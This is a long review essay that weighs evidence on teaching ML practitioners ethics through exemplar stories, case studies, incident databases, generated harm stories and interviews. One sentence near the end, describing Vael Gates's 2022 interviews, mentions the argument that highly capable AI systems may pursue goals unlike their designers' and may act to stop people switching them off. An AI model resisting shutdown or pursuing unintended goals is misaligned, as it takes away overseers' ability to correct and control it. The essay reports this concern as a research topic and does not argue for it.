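Volunteering increased more among participants who read attainable stories than among those who read the news (effect size d = 0.73). The difference between unattainable stories and the news was smaller (d = 0.32) and could easily be due to chance. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the stories, because participants who read about volunteers also wrote letters urging their friends to volunteer, and the news readers did not. Writing such a letter might commit a person to volunteering regardless of what they had just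 read.

The comparison between attainable and unattainable stories avoids this problem because both groups wrote letters. The difference favoured the attainable stories and was fairly large (d = 0.65), but with about 18 people in each group it was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). In a second analysis, which covered only whether people volunteered at all, the advantage for attainable stories was significant. The experiment is encouraging, but it had a good chance of detecting only very large effects, and whether its result is statistically significant depends on the analysis used.

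In the second experiment, 107 fourteen-year-olds at a middle school completed surveys before and after eight weekly lessons. Some classes discussed and praised good people they knew, such as friends, relatives and teachers. Others did the same with figures such as Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King Jr. Twelve weeks after the first survey, the pupils who had discussed people they knew reported more volunteering than the others. The effect size was f = 0.22, which corresponds to a d of about 0.44 for two groups of similar size.

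The researchers could not assign individual pupils at random, so they assigned four existing classes, two to each kind of exemplar. A popular classmate organising a charity event could therefore have caused some of the difference. The pupils mostly reported their own volunteering on a five-point scale. A teacher or an older sister is both more similar to a pupil than Mother Teresa and easier to copy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of relatability and attainability.

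Oddly, the two groups reported different amounts of volunteering but did not differ in how much they intended to volunteer. A researcher who measured only intentions would have concluded that the choice of exemplar made no difference.

### A larger test with American readers

Han, Workman and colleagues tried to separate the two features in *Which moral exemplars inspire prosociality?* In their first experiment, 100 students at Calvin University in Michigan read about either a recent graduate of their own university or a famous figure, Rosa Parks or Nelson Mandela. Those who read about the graduate felt more inspired (d = 0.42), but the experiment measured only feelings.

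The main experiments used 401 people recruited online and 218 students at the University of Alabama. Each participant read 26 short stories, all of one type. In one relatable story, Albert, a 21-year-old American graduate, covers a restaurant shift for a colleague whose brother has died. In the unrelatable version, Anya, a 65-year-old Russian pensioner, does the same. In the unattainable versions, Albert or Anya covers the colleague's shifts for another two weeks. A fifth group read about people who were successful but not especially moral, such as a talented chef. Before and after reading, participants said how many hours they planned to volunteer in the next month and how much of a small payment they would give to charity.

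The type of story had no significant effect on giving or on plans to volunteer in either sample. Even the stories about good deeds did not clearly increase either one more than the stories about chefs did. Planned volunteering rose most, on average, after the unrelatable, unattainable stories, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The rise was 0.88 hours in the online sample and 1.00 hours among the students, compared with 0.47 and 0.40 after the relatable, attainable stories. These differences could well be due to chance, so the results don't support either kind of story over the other.

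The researchers nevertheless conclude that relatability is what inspires people. They base this on a path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how the variables in a chain are related. Relatable stories led readers to rate the person as more similar to themselves. Readers who gave higher similarity ratings felt more elevation, and those who felt more elevation increased their plans to volunteer. Among the students, the chain also led to plans to donate.

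Random assignment supports only the first link in this chain. The experimenters randomly assigned people to read about Albert or Anya, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects. But they did not control who felt similar to Albert or uplifted by him. A warm-hearted person may feel close to strangers, enjoy stories about kindness and be open to more volunteering, without any of these causing the others. Similarly, a researcher who is already careful might see herself in a careful engineer, feel uplifted, and plan extra tests that she would soon have thought of anyway.

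A chain can also look strong when the story has no overall benefit, because the story may discourage people in some other way. For example, Albert's good deed may be so ordinary that readers feel they already do enough. Anyone deciding which story to tell needs to know the overall effect, and the experiments did not detect one.

In *Relatable and Attainable Moral Exemplars as Sources for Moral Elevation and Pleasantness*, Han and Dawson analysed the same data story by story and found that relatability predicted elevation, more strongly when the deed also seemed attainable. Because the participants were the same, this is not independent evidence, and the analysis did not include giving or volunteering.

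The Korean and American results may conflict because the participants used the stories differently. The Koreans wrote letters or held discussions, whereas the Americans read and rated them. Han and Graham pooled the data in *Considerations for Effective Use of Moral Exemplars in Education* and found that attainable or relatable exemplars did better with the active methods than with reading alone. The interaction was small, however, and country or outcome could explain it just as well, since every active session took place in Korea and measured volunteering, while every reading session took place in the United States and measured donations. The pooled groups showed twelve positive effects and ten negative ones, so stories about good people should not be assumed to be harmless.

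### What people predict and what they do

Many of these results are based on what people say they plan to do. An experiment at VU University in Amsterdam shows that what people say they would do can differ greatly from what they actually do when doing right means opposing someone in authority.

A formally dressed experimenter told each student about a study in Rome that had cut people off from all sight and sound. He said the participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had refused to stop when two of them asked. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the dangers. He left the student alone in a room with a computer, and with university research committee forms and a mailbox for reporting him anonymously.

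A separate group of students read a detailed description of this situation and predicted what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves (138 students) | Predicted for the average student | What 149 other students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

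Nearly two thirds of the people asked to predict their own behavior expected to report the experimenter, but fewer than one in ten of the students who faced him did. Nine of the 14 who reported him had first written the message he wanted. The majority who complied did not differ significantly from the other students on six broad personality traits, so they were not obviously worse people.

The students had little to lose and could report simply by putting a form in a mailbox in the same room. A researcher who objects to her own company's release may risk her job. She seems unlikely to predict her own behaviour much better, though she may judge the situation more realistically than a student reading about a strange experiment, because she knows the product and the managers.

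This is a problem for any evaluation that gives people an engineer's story and then asks whether they would speak up, because most would probably have said yes before reading it. Comparing two groups could still be informative if both exaggerate equally, but a story about courage may well encourage exaggeration. The story itself could also have less effect, because a reader who is sure she would have objected has no reason to think its lesson applies to her.

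### Choosing between a peer and a famous engineer

Applying these findings to ML requires extrapolation, because they concern volunteering and donating rather than design work. Someone deciding whether to tutor children already knows that tutoring is good and mainly has to find the time, but the researcher with the medicines model may not have noticed the gap in her tests.

If a teacher has to pick one story, the peer who added a test before release still looks like the better choice. Adding a test might take an afternoon, whereas Boisjoly and the dismissed OpenAI researchers are examples of how much people can lose by objecting. The Korean results somewhat favour deeds that readers could manage themselves, and ML researchers also seem to prefer material by people in their own field. The American results make this choice less certain. When Han, Workman and colleagues had people rate the stories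 in advance, the more demanding deeds were also rated slightly more uplifting, at about 5.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.3 or 5.4 for the easier ones. Readers may soon forget a story about an extra test, even if the deed is easy to copy.

A story about a peer is probably less likely to cause resentment at the start of a project, before readers have released anything they might feel the need to defend. It might also help to choose someone who nearly made the same mistake. Han and Dawson cite the philosopher Athanassoulis, who argues that imperfect exemplars suit education better than perfectly virtuous ones. It is harder to accuse an engineer of looking down on others if the engineer had the release ready, remembered the children at the last minute and was embarrassed about it. Nobody appears to have tested either idea on ML researchers.

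The action in the story should probably also be similar to the one the teacher wants readers to take. In the Korean school, the pupils who discussed people they knew reported more volunteering with youth, religious and arts organisations, but not significantly more with general charities. Han and colleagues suggest that pupils took up the kinds of work their exemplars did that were open to people their age. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it is tentative. If they are right, a story about an engineer who refused a military contract might make readers think harder about military contracts but not prompt them to test the medicines model on children's doses.

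## How well case teaching works compared with other ethics training

Many engineers who know the story of Boisjoly or the Citicorp tower learned it as a case in an ethics course. In case teaching, a class reads about one situation, argues about what the people in it should have done, and looks at what happened. Other teachers lecture on rules, hold general discussions or have students practise making decisions. Researchers have studied hundreds of ethics courses in science, medicine and business, and their results can help people decide whether to spend an hour of teaching on a story.

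The cases in these courses may be invented and may not include an engineer who objects to anything. Researchers usually measure the outcome with a test or questionnaire, not by looking at conduct at work.

### What the pooled results show

A 2009 meta-analysis pooled the numerical results of 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found a modest benefit overall. The more successful courses used cases, got students to take part, and let them practise the kind of decision they would face at work. They also tended to be separate seminars rather than part of an existing course.

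That is encouraging for case teaching, but these features probably often occur together. A case-based seminar gives students more to do than a lecture, and it may attract a more enthusiastic teacher, so the comparison can't show whether adding a case to an otherwise unchanged course would improve it. The size of the benefit also depended on the evaluator's field and on what they measured, which are unrelated to how well the students were taught.

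A larger 2017 meta-analysis of 66 studies, 106 courses and 10,069 participants found greater benefits. Teaching may have improved since the earlier studies, or teachers may have become better at writing tests that match their courses.

Another review from 2017 sorted 330 ethics training programmes into eight types, according to what they taught and how, and estimated how well each type worked. The table shows four of these types. The last column converts d into the number of times in 100 that a randomly chosen trained person would score higher on a test than a randomly chosen untrained person, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If the training did nothing, this number would be about 50.

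| Type of training | Effect size d | Times in 100 that the trained person scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Professional decision processes | 0.50 | 64 |
| Field-specific compliance | 0.46 | 63 |
| Norm adherence | 0.37 | 60 |
| General discussion | 0.31 | 59 |

The reviewers called general discussion and norm adherence "considerably less effective" than the other two types, which seems strong for a difference of three to five comparisons in 100. Even with the best type in the table, an untrained person would do better than a trained one more than a third of the time.

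A teacher can use a case in any of these types of training, so case teaching does not have its own row. The Challenger story could start a general discussion about courage, or it could give students practice deciding what to do with poor data and an impatient customer. The ranking slightly favours the second use. For the medicines model, this would mean asking students what they would write to their supervisor on Thursday evening, instead of whether the release was ethical.

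But the ranking is a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned students to the types of training, so the programmes could also have differed in their students, teachers and tests. Field-specific compliance courses might do well partly because they often end by testing students on the rules they teach.

Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2021), in *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, give some support to this suspicion. They analysed 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, separating the results by type of learning outcome. Students gained more knowledge from courses that had them discuss ethical standards and apply them in practice. For the other outcomes, the successful courses tended not to cover ethical standards. The same compliance course could therefore look good or bad depending on what its evaluator measured.

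Katsarov and colleagues also found that courses worked best when learners were emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Courses based mainly on intellectual deliberation, which many teachers regard as the gold standard, were significantly less effective. Some findings from earlier reviews, such as the advantage of teaching people from a single discipline together, disappeared when the analysis accounted for several course features at once, and the same may happen to the 2009 advice on course design.

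Engineer stories are easy to teach in the less effective way. A class that debates whether Boisjoly should have gone over his managers' heads is discussing somebody else's problem. The students could instead play the engineers on the conference call and try to persuade classmates who want to launch, using the same incomplete chart, much as Pappas and Berne's students rehearsed speaking up.

*What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, a meta-analysis of business ethics training, similarly reports that professional, focused and workshop-based programmes did especially well. A workshop on releasing medical models would fit that description better than a term of lectures on technology and society.

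### Changing the case itself

Courses differ in so many ways that we learn little about what makes a good case by comparing them. We can learn more from experiments that give people the same case and vary what they do with it. One experiment used a case called "Big Pharma", about two junior researchers, Robin and Jason, in a laboratory that depends on drug company money. They are testing the same protein in different animals. Jason's results are excellent and Robin's are poor. When she confides in him, he tells her that the industry cares about results and the funding will go elsewhere if the laboratory doesn't produce them. She suspects he is hinting at something improper, and she leaves without telling Davis, who runs the laboratory, the real reason. Six months later she learns that the laboratory has lost its funding after an investigation into fabricated data.

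Some participants then read three other versions of the story. In one, a trusted faculty member urges Robin to take the matter to the department chair and the dean. In another, Robin tells Davis what she suspects. In the last, Davis suggests that Robin repeat her study and ask Jason for his data. After each version, they had to say what Robin should do next.

Participants who read the alternatives learned less, made less use of the strategies for thinking through an ethical problem, and made decisions that were less ethical, even though thinking about choices sounds like better teaching than just absorbing an ending. In the same experiment, asking people to list the consequences for Robin, Davis, Jason, their department, the university and future research paid for by drug companies had no effect on any of these outcomes.

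The extra scenarios may have given people too much to keep track of. Someone who has read four versions of Robin's story has to remember which one happened before she can learn from it. The researchers recommend clear, simpler cases with a single outcome for teachers who want the kinds of learning the study measured. A class that spent several weeks on the alternatives might do better, but a reading group with only an hour should probably leave them out.

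Their advice conflicts with the need to tell true stories accurately. The accurate version of the Challenger story is longer and more complicated than the heroic version, which is clear and has a single outcome. A teacher can get around this by accurately describing one decision from the record, such as when engineers gave low priority to testing the O-rings in the cold. A single decision is short enough to follow and can be explained without making anyone a villain.

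Emotion seems worth keeping in a case. Members of the same research group reported in 2011 that emotionally rich cases improved learning and helped people apply it elsewhere. This fits what Katsarov and colleagues found about emotional involvement, although feeling something while reading about Robin is different from feeling it while trying to solve a problem. The story of the engineer who remembered the children at the last minute and was embarrassed could provide some emotion without a disaster or a ruined career.

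The Big Pharma case also shows how a clear outcome can teach a doubtful lesson. Robin refuses the work but says nothing to anyone in authority. She finds another job, leaving her colleagues in place, and feels relieved when the laboratory gets into trouble. A student could reasonably conclude that the safest response to suspected fraud is to leave quietly. Someone choosing an engineer story should check which actions turn out well for the character, because readers may copy those rather than what the teacher meant to illustrate.

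Another case in the experiment put participants in the position of a retired building contractor on a city council. The contractor notices that the winning bid for a community centre fails one of the required criteria. Nobody else has noticed, and the council wants to start work soon. Applying a lesson from a cell biology laboratory to a building contract takes some imagination, as does applying a lesson about rubber seals to a model that answers questions about medicines. This is a reason to prefer cases from ML when good ones are available.

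### Courses for computing students

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did, is an obvious source of ML cases. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes its use in the first lecture of a graduate course on the social and ethical side of AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The database then held more than 2,000 reports on over 400 incidents. Each student looked through ten incidents, picked one and answered questions about it, including who was responsible, who was harmed and what had been done in response. Teams of four then searched for an incident not yet in the database and submitted a report on it.

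Of the 36 students who took part, 30 completed questionnaires both before and after the class. Two thirds said using the database had made them more motivated to take the course, and nobody said it had made them less motivated. The students also chose the value they considered most urgent for the responsible use of ML, from a list that included fairness, safety and privacy. The number choosing safety rose from nine to twelve, and the number choosing accountability and governance rose from three to six. Fairness and transparency each fell by three. Eighteen of the 30 students gave the same answer both times.

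Feffer and colleagues tested whether the overall pattern of answers had changed more than chance would explain. Their two tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34, so neither result was statistically significant. They describe these values as somewhat close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but both are well above it. They are right that a test of this kind needs a much larger class.

The study also had no control group, so discussion with classmates or answering the same question again could have changed some answers. Two of the three researchers taught on the course. They acknowledge that students may have felt obliged to support the instructor's research, even though the instructors could not see who had opted out.

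For engineer stories, the students' comments are more interesting than the numbers. One student noticed that "many of the engineers knew the risk these programs had" but had done nothing until the media took an interest. Another still believed that developers should promote good values but wasn't sure how they could do so technically. The incident reports are mostly about harm, and these students seem to have learned from them that things go wrong and that engineers let it happen. A researcher who reads the database could even conclude that staying silent about risks is the professional norm.

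A teacher could address this by pairing an incident with an engineer's story. After reading about a model that gave harmful medical advice, students might read about a developer who caught a similar fault before release and see which test found it. That would answer the second student's question. Feffer and colleagues did not try this, and suitable examples would be hard to find.

At Northeastern University in Boston, philosophers taught short sessions inside ordinary computer science courses, including ones on AI, ML and cybersecurity. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the sessions in autumn 2021. The courses had 462 students at the start of the term. The team registered its plans before the study began, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

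The sessions aimed to change some beliefs the teachers often met in class. Many students thought that technologies are neutral tools, so the user is responsible for any ethical problem. Some thought that compliance staff would deal with problems later, or that the law settles what a designer ought to do. Others expected every ethical problem to have a purely technical solution. Each of these beliefs would excuse the researcher who never tested her medicines model on children's doses. The computer scientists who told Do and colleagues that they relied on an ethics board similarly assumed that someone else would deal with problems.

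In the AI course, students discussed whether a self-driving car should swerve to save two people if doing so would kill one. They then learned to list everyone a system might affect and identify where those people's interests conflict. In another session, they looked for sources of bias in real tools, such as one for screening families in Allegheny County. For homework, they chose an AI application and described who might gain or lose from it and the worst that could happen if it became widely used. Each course spent at most two class meetings on this training.

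Kopec and colleagues report that students' moral attitudes improved, and that students were more motivated and felt better prepared to deal with ethical problems in their field. These are good results for so little teaching, but they come from surveys, and nobody examined what the students later built. The homework is arguably more promising than the survey results, because a student who has to list everyone affected by a medicines model has a good chance of including children, even without having read a story about anyone.

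The Northeastern approach goes against the 2009 finding that separate seminars did better than teaching within existing courses. Kopec and colleagues argue that isolated ethics courses are unlikely to have lasting effects, and that students need to meet ethical questions repeatedly throughout their degree. A field study in science and engineering compared the two formats with a control group. Both improved participants' perspective-taking, moral courage and moral efficacy (roughly, confidence in handling a moral problem). Neither improved moral judgment or knowledge of responsible research practice, and the separate courses were no better than the embedded sessions.

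The participants were not randomly assigned to the formats, so those who took an ethics course may have differed from the others to begin with. Any survey that finds more reflection among people who took an ethics course has the same problem, because reflective people may choose such courses or remember them better. The field study is more informative than such a survey because it measured people before and after the teaching, but it can't completely rule out that earlier differences explain the results. For now, there seems to be little reason to delay using a good case until the timetable has room for a new course.

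### What a good test score can hide

Students usually know what an ethics teacher hopes to hear. In the Carnegie Mellon class, nobody mentioned safety when asked before the lecture which topics, tools or applications they wanted to learn about. Yet nine of the 30 students who completed both questionnaires picked safety as the most urgent value when it appeared on a list. The two questions were different, but the answers show how much a prompt can help. A release form for the medicines model may not prompt the researcher to think about children. A more demanding test would give students a technical report that omits the age group, ask for general comments, and see whether anyone mentions the omission.

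A good score soon after a class is also weak evidence that the lesson will last. Feffer and colleagues asked students to complete the second questionnaire within three days of the class. A researcher might not release her first model until years after her ethics course, by which time she may remember the steel plates in the Citicorp tower and the hurricane but not what made LeMessurier check his calculations. The vivid details might instead help her recall the lesson, but we can't learn which happens from studies that end after a few days.

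Greater confidence after training is also an ambiguous result. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that some studies of training in responsible research found small benefits, others found little or none, and some found harm. In some settings, trainees became overconfident about handling ethical problems and overemphasised how ethical they were. The paper's own intervention also failed to have the predicted effect, and it seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise.

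That makes it hard to tell whether students who leave a course feeling better prepared, as those at Northeastern did, really are. They may have learned to list the people a system affects and be right to feel more capable, or they may be as overconfident as the Amsterdam students who predicted they would report the experimenter. A teacher could find out more by having students analyze an unfamiliar system and checking whether the confident ones miss fewer problems.

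Ethics teaching can sometimes change what people do. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites two randomised trials by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the second of which directly repeated the first. In both, classes on animal ethics led students to eat less meat at a local restaurant. This is much better evidence than a questionnaire because the trials were randomised and measured what students ate.

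However, choosing lunch is easier than changing a release. The students knew which dishes contained meat, could easily order something else, and did not need anyone's permission. The researcher with the medicines model has none of these advantages, and the supervisor who can overrule her may never have taken the class.

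## Stories and conversations tried on working ML practitioners

An ethics class usually comes years before a researcher releases anything, and many researchers never take one. A story told at work could reach researchers while they are still choosing their tests. Nahar and colleagues came closest to trying this. They sought out people whom ethics programmes tend to miss, whom they call non-champions: practitioners with no prior motivation or formal role in responsible AI work. They suspected that earlier teams had mostly tried their tools on volunteers who already cared about responsible AI.

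### Why another template would not help

In 2023 the research team spent about 22 hours watching meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted to do more about responsible AI. The organisation had a governance team, which had written templates and training modules and coached people individually. Hardly anyone used the material. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing.

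One data scientist skipped the sections of a template on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her current task. A developer said she would use the risk templates only if someone made her. Another team completed them after the fact to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked directly about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

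Nahar and colleagues think news coverage may partly explain this. People had read so much about biased hiring software and prison algorithms that they took responsible AI to be about race and gender, and thought it didn't apply to projects that involved neither. This is a guess based on one organisation, where the researchers had to rely on notes because they couldn't record. It is consistent with Do and colleagues' interviews, in which computer scientists agreed that consequences matter but excused their own projects. The researcher with the medicines model might likewise write "none" in a box for listing the groups her system could harm.

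### Designing a story that is hard to dismiss

The team wanted to give such people what learning theorists call a disorienting dilemma, an experience that upsets something they had taken for granted. For advice on writing one, they consulted *Made to Stick*, a business book about why people remember some ideas and forget others. They chose five qualities and called stories with these qualities "sticky".

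The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write 120 sticky stories and 120 ordinary ones about 15 AI applications. After comparing its judgments with their own on a smaller set, they used it to judge whether each story was surprising, concrete, severe and relevant.

| Quality | What the team wanted | Sticky stories | Ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | A harm that readers would not expect | 78% | 35% |
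| Concrete | Named people and details that readers can picture | 100% | 2% |
| Severe | A harm serious enough to demand attention | 99% | 68% |
| Relevant | A fit with the reader's own system and field | 89% | 98% |
| Diverse | Different people and kinds of harm (distance between stories) | 0.156 | 0.098 |

The ordinary stories came from a single request to the model, while the sticky ones took several steps. The program paired a list of harm types with a list of people the system might affect, including those developers tend to forget, such as film producers for a film recommender. It generated a story for each pair, prompted the model for less typical versions, and favoured stories that resembled few of the others. It then revised these for detail and severity and kept the two most severe. For the medicines model, a story might be about a grandfather minding a toddler for the weekend instead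 of the patient.

Sticky stories scored slightly lower on relevance because some were too dramatic to believe. The severity scores are less reliable than the others because GPT-4o rated some ordinary stories as severe when the human judge did not. Correcting for this would widen the severity gap between sticky and ordinary stories.

### Twenty-nine practitioners and their own projects

To attract non-champions, the team advertised a study of ML evaluation in general, without emphasizing ethics. It received 291 responses and screened out people who showed a strong interest in responsible AI, but five of the 29 who completed the study turned out to be champions.

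Each participant brought a real project and worked through two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment template while thinking aloud. One part asked about unfair allocation of resources and opportunities, and the other about output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people. The researchers randomized the order of the two parts and showed no stories during the first one each participant did. For the second, they randomly gave each participant either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones, all about that person's own system. The published averages are consistent with 16 people getting sticky stories and 13 getting ordinary ones.

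| Average per person | Ordinary group, no stories yet | Ordinary group, with stories | Sticky group, no stories yet | Sticky group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the task | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | – | 0.31 | – | 1.38 |

With stories in front of them, the sticky group spent twice as long as the ordinary group and listed one more harm per person. The effect sizes (d) were about 1.4 for time and 1.0 for harms, both very large for a few hundred words of fiction.

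The paper's introduction says that readers of sticky stories spent "10 times more" time. This makes sense only as a comparison of increases, because the sticky group's 16.6 minutes was twice the ordinary group's 8.3 and about three times its own earlier 5.4. The sticky group's time rose by 11.2 minutes and the ordinary group's by 0.8, a ratio of 14. In percentages, the increases were 207% and 11%, a ratio of about 19. Averaging each person's own increase might give a ratio closer to ten. All these ratios are unstable because the ordinary group's increase was so close to zero. If that group had finished 24 seconds sooner, the ratio of 14 would have been 28. It is safer to say that the sticky group spent twice as long as the ordinary group.

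The sticky group had also been quicker on the first task, before anyone had read a story, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Their lower starting point would make any percentage increase look bigger. The gap on the second task remained large after the team adjusted for each person's time on the first.

The recordings help explain how participants used the extra minutes. Seventeen expressed surprise or enthusiasm, and 15 of them had read sticky stories. One participant, who worked on programs that write code, said at the start that they didn't really believe in responsible AI, spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. They called the sticky stories implausible, but then admitted that a model could learn to favour code written around English. By the end they had decided that some of what they had considered tool problems belonged under responsible AI.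 By contrast, a reader of ordinary stories asked whether they could copy and paste one into the form. The champions listed much the same harms whichever kind of story they read, as one would expect of people who were already trying.

### Other explanations for the gap

Everyone did the task without stories first, so the study can't measure how much better any story is than none. People might do better the second time because of practice, or worse because they are tired. The comparison between sticky and ordinary stories doesn't have this problem, since both groups read their stories during the second task. The ordinary group listed slightly fewer harms the second time, so practice alone doesn't seem to have helped much.

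Relevance is evidently not enough to make people read a story closely. The ordinary stories also described the reader's own project, and GPT-4o had rated such stories as more relevant than the sticky ones, yet people skimmed them. The two kinds of story differed most in concreteness and surprise, but the team changed several qualities at once and so cannot say which of them mattered. A true engineer story taken from good records would have plenty of concrete detail. It would be harder to make surprising, particularly if it were about Challenger, because readers already know the ending.

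Some of the extra time was spent reading. Participants could ask for up to three more stories, and one person read five and took 31 minutes. The sticky group listed about one harm every seven minutes, compared with one every six minutes in the ordinary group, so the stories kept people working longer but did not make them find harms faster. An instruction to spend 15 minutes on the form might have produced as many harms, but the study had no group that received one. However, many people in the organisation that the team had observed did as little as possible when given instructions. A story that makes them want to continue would be worth having even if it works only by getting them to spend longer on the form.

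The count of new categories is also hard to interpret, because the team started from published lists of harm types to build the sticky stories and used one of the same sources to sort participants' answers. Reading two stories about different harm types could therefore add two new categories to a participant's count, which is more than the average gain of 1.38. Someone who borrows an idea from a story may still have found a real fault in her system, but she hasn't necessarily become better at finding faults without help.

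The result does not yet show that stories about engineers would change how researchers work. The sample was small, each person took part in one session with a researcher present, and the participants listed harms rather than redesigning a system. The stories were also invented, and none included an engineer. The team worked hardest to make each story about harm to people who use the reader's own system. A story about another engineer's product would lose that feature, though it might make up for this by being true. Several participants complained that a story was far-fetched, an objection that would not apply to real events.

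### What participants said two months later

Of the nine people who answered the follow-up survey, six had read sticky stories, and all six described changes. One was recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. The participant who had dismissed responsible AI now checked data for safety before training on it and had added several layers of safety and legal filters. Others mentioned stricter labelling, expert review of data, and ways for users to give feedback. One team had rewritten its terms and conditions to set out its safeguards.

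The three readers of ordinary stories had done less. One meant to use AI more responsibly but had no plan, and another had changed nothing. The third had plans for later and had shared some lessons from the session with the company's responsible AI team.

These answers are more encouraging than a rise in harms listed, because they describe real systems. But better labelling and expert review are ordinary good practice, and some of these teams may have been planning them already. The survey asked people what they had done "based on the findings from our session", which encourages them to credit the session. The changes also differ in value. If the medicines researcher adds a line to her terms telling parents not to rely on the model, she may protect herself from a lawsuit without making the model's answers about children's doses more accurate.

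### News of real failures while a prompt is being written

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses real incidents. It runs alongside the software in which a developer writes a prompt, the instructions for a language model. Each time the developer tries out the prompt, the tool turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares this embedding with those of more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database, which Feffer and colleagues used in their class.

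A small symbol shows how many reports resemble the prompt, with closer matches in red and looser ones in orange. Clicking it opens a sidebar of headlines, along with possible uses and harms that a language model has generated. The full version of the tool, unlike the "Lite" version, also has a diagram that branches from the product to its uses, then to the people affected, and then to the harms they might suffer. Users can edit or delete any branch.

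The symbol measures how much a prompt resembles past news, which is only a rough guide to danger. The medicines model would probably bring up stories about chatbots giving bad medical advice. Even a serious fault would produce no warning if no journalist had written about it.

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts. Half were software engineers, and only four were AI researchers. Each person first listed harms that a program for summarising emails might cause. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a program for detecting toxic comments, using the full tool, the Lite version or a written guide based partly on Microsoft's advice. Finally, they listed possible harms from a program for summarising articles, without the tool or guide.

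Users of the full tool listed 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first (d = 1.21), and users of the Lite version listed 3.00 more (d = 1.27). The number barely changed for people who had used the guide, falling by 0.14, so practice is unlikely to explain the gains. This is a better test of learning than Nahar and colleagues' study, because people had to think of the harms themselves, and for a different program. However, the last task came immediately after the tool, and summarising articles is so similar to summarising emails that people did not have to apply the lesson to a very different program.

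We also don't know whether the extra harms were worth finding. Three raters, from a pool of seven people with experience in responsible AI, scored each harm for likelihood and severity, and the averages did not change significantly. But the raters barely agreed with one another. For example, the harm that a wrong summary might damage journalists' reputations got likelihood scores of 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. With so little agreement, a real change in quality, for better or worse, could easily go undetected.

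The news reports may have contributed little. Participants rated the panel of incidents lower than the tool's other features. Some said the reports had little to do with their prompt, and some did not want to stop and read an article. No group received the headlines without the generated harms, so the effect of the headlines alone is unknown.

To find more relevant incidents, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches products to incidents by features such as type of technology, field of use and intended users, as well as by similar wording. For an email marketing tool, a search by wording alone picked out an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge. *RiskLens* picked out one in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, which is much closer to how someone might misuse the product.

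Twenty-one students and researchers then used the system to revise a plan for assessing a product's risks, and they rated the revised plan higher on all 11 scales. The study had no comparison group, and people usually think a plan has improved after they spend an hour or so working on it. The participants also became more confident, which is not always a good sign after ethics training.

One more experiment tested invented stories, this time in medicine. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave some participants in a user study short generated stories about how a health product might help or hurt its users. Participants who read no stories put 79.1 percent of their answers under privacy and well-being, while those who read stories spread their answers more evenly over all 17 types of harm on the list. A wider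 search might well lead the medicines researcher to the missing age group, but if most of the danger from a product concerns privacy, answers that concentrate on privacy are better.

### Talking to researchers

In a conversation, unlike a story, a researcher who finds an idea far-fetched can object and get an answer. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates talked with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading ML conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They discussed two arguments for worrying about highly intelligent systems. One is that such systems will pursue something slightly different from what their designers intended. The other is that the systems will have reason to stop people from switching them off.

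Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it led them to do something new at work. Because nearly everyone replied, the figures can't be inflated much by enthusiasts being more likely to answer. That bias is a serious worry with the nine replies Nahar and colleagues received.

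There was also no control group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed, so some of the 42 might have changed their minds that summer anyway. The person who had interviewed them asked the question, so some might have been too polite to say that the interview had made no difference. "New action" could cover anything from starting a project to mentioning the subject to a colleague.

These replies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what a conversation would achieve now. About a quarter of the interviewees had not heard of AI safety. Twenty-two percent thought that AI with broadly human abilities would never arrive, most often because they did not see how the progress of the time would lead to it. Few researchers are likely to be so unfamiliar with the subject now, and someone who has already heard the arguments and rejected them may be harder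 to persuade.

None of the 12 people who acted had told Gates they were interested in doing research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, so stated interest did not predict who would act in this group. But Gates did not ask everyone, and with so few people this could be chance.

Gates went on to found Arkose, which held one-to-one calls with 311 ML professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, when ChatGPT was already familiar. Seventy-eight percent of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 percent gave feedback, so about two in five of all participants are known to have said this. Arkose reports that only 2.3 percent of the people it approached responded, which suggests that those who took a call were unusually open to it. Even so, Arkose judged that 46 percent of those who came through cold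 emails had no prior knowledge of AI safety. Arkose closed for lack of funding.

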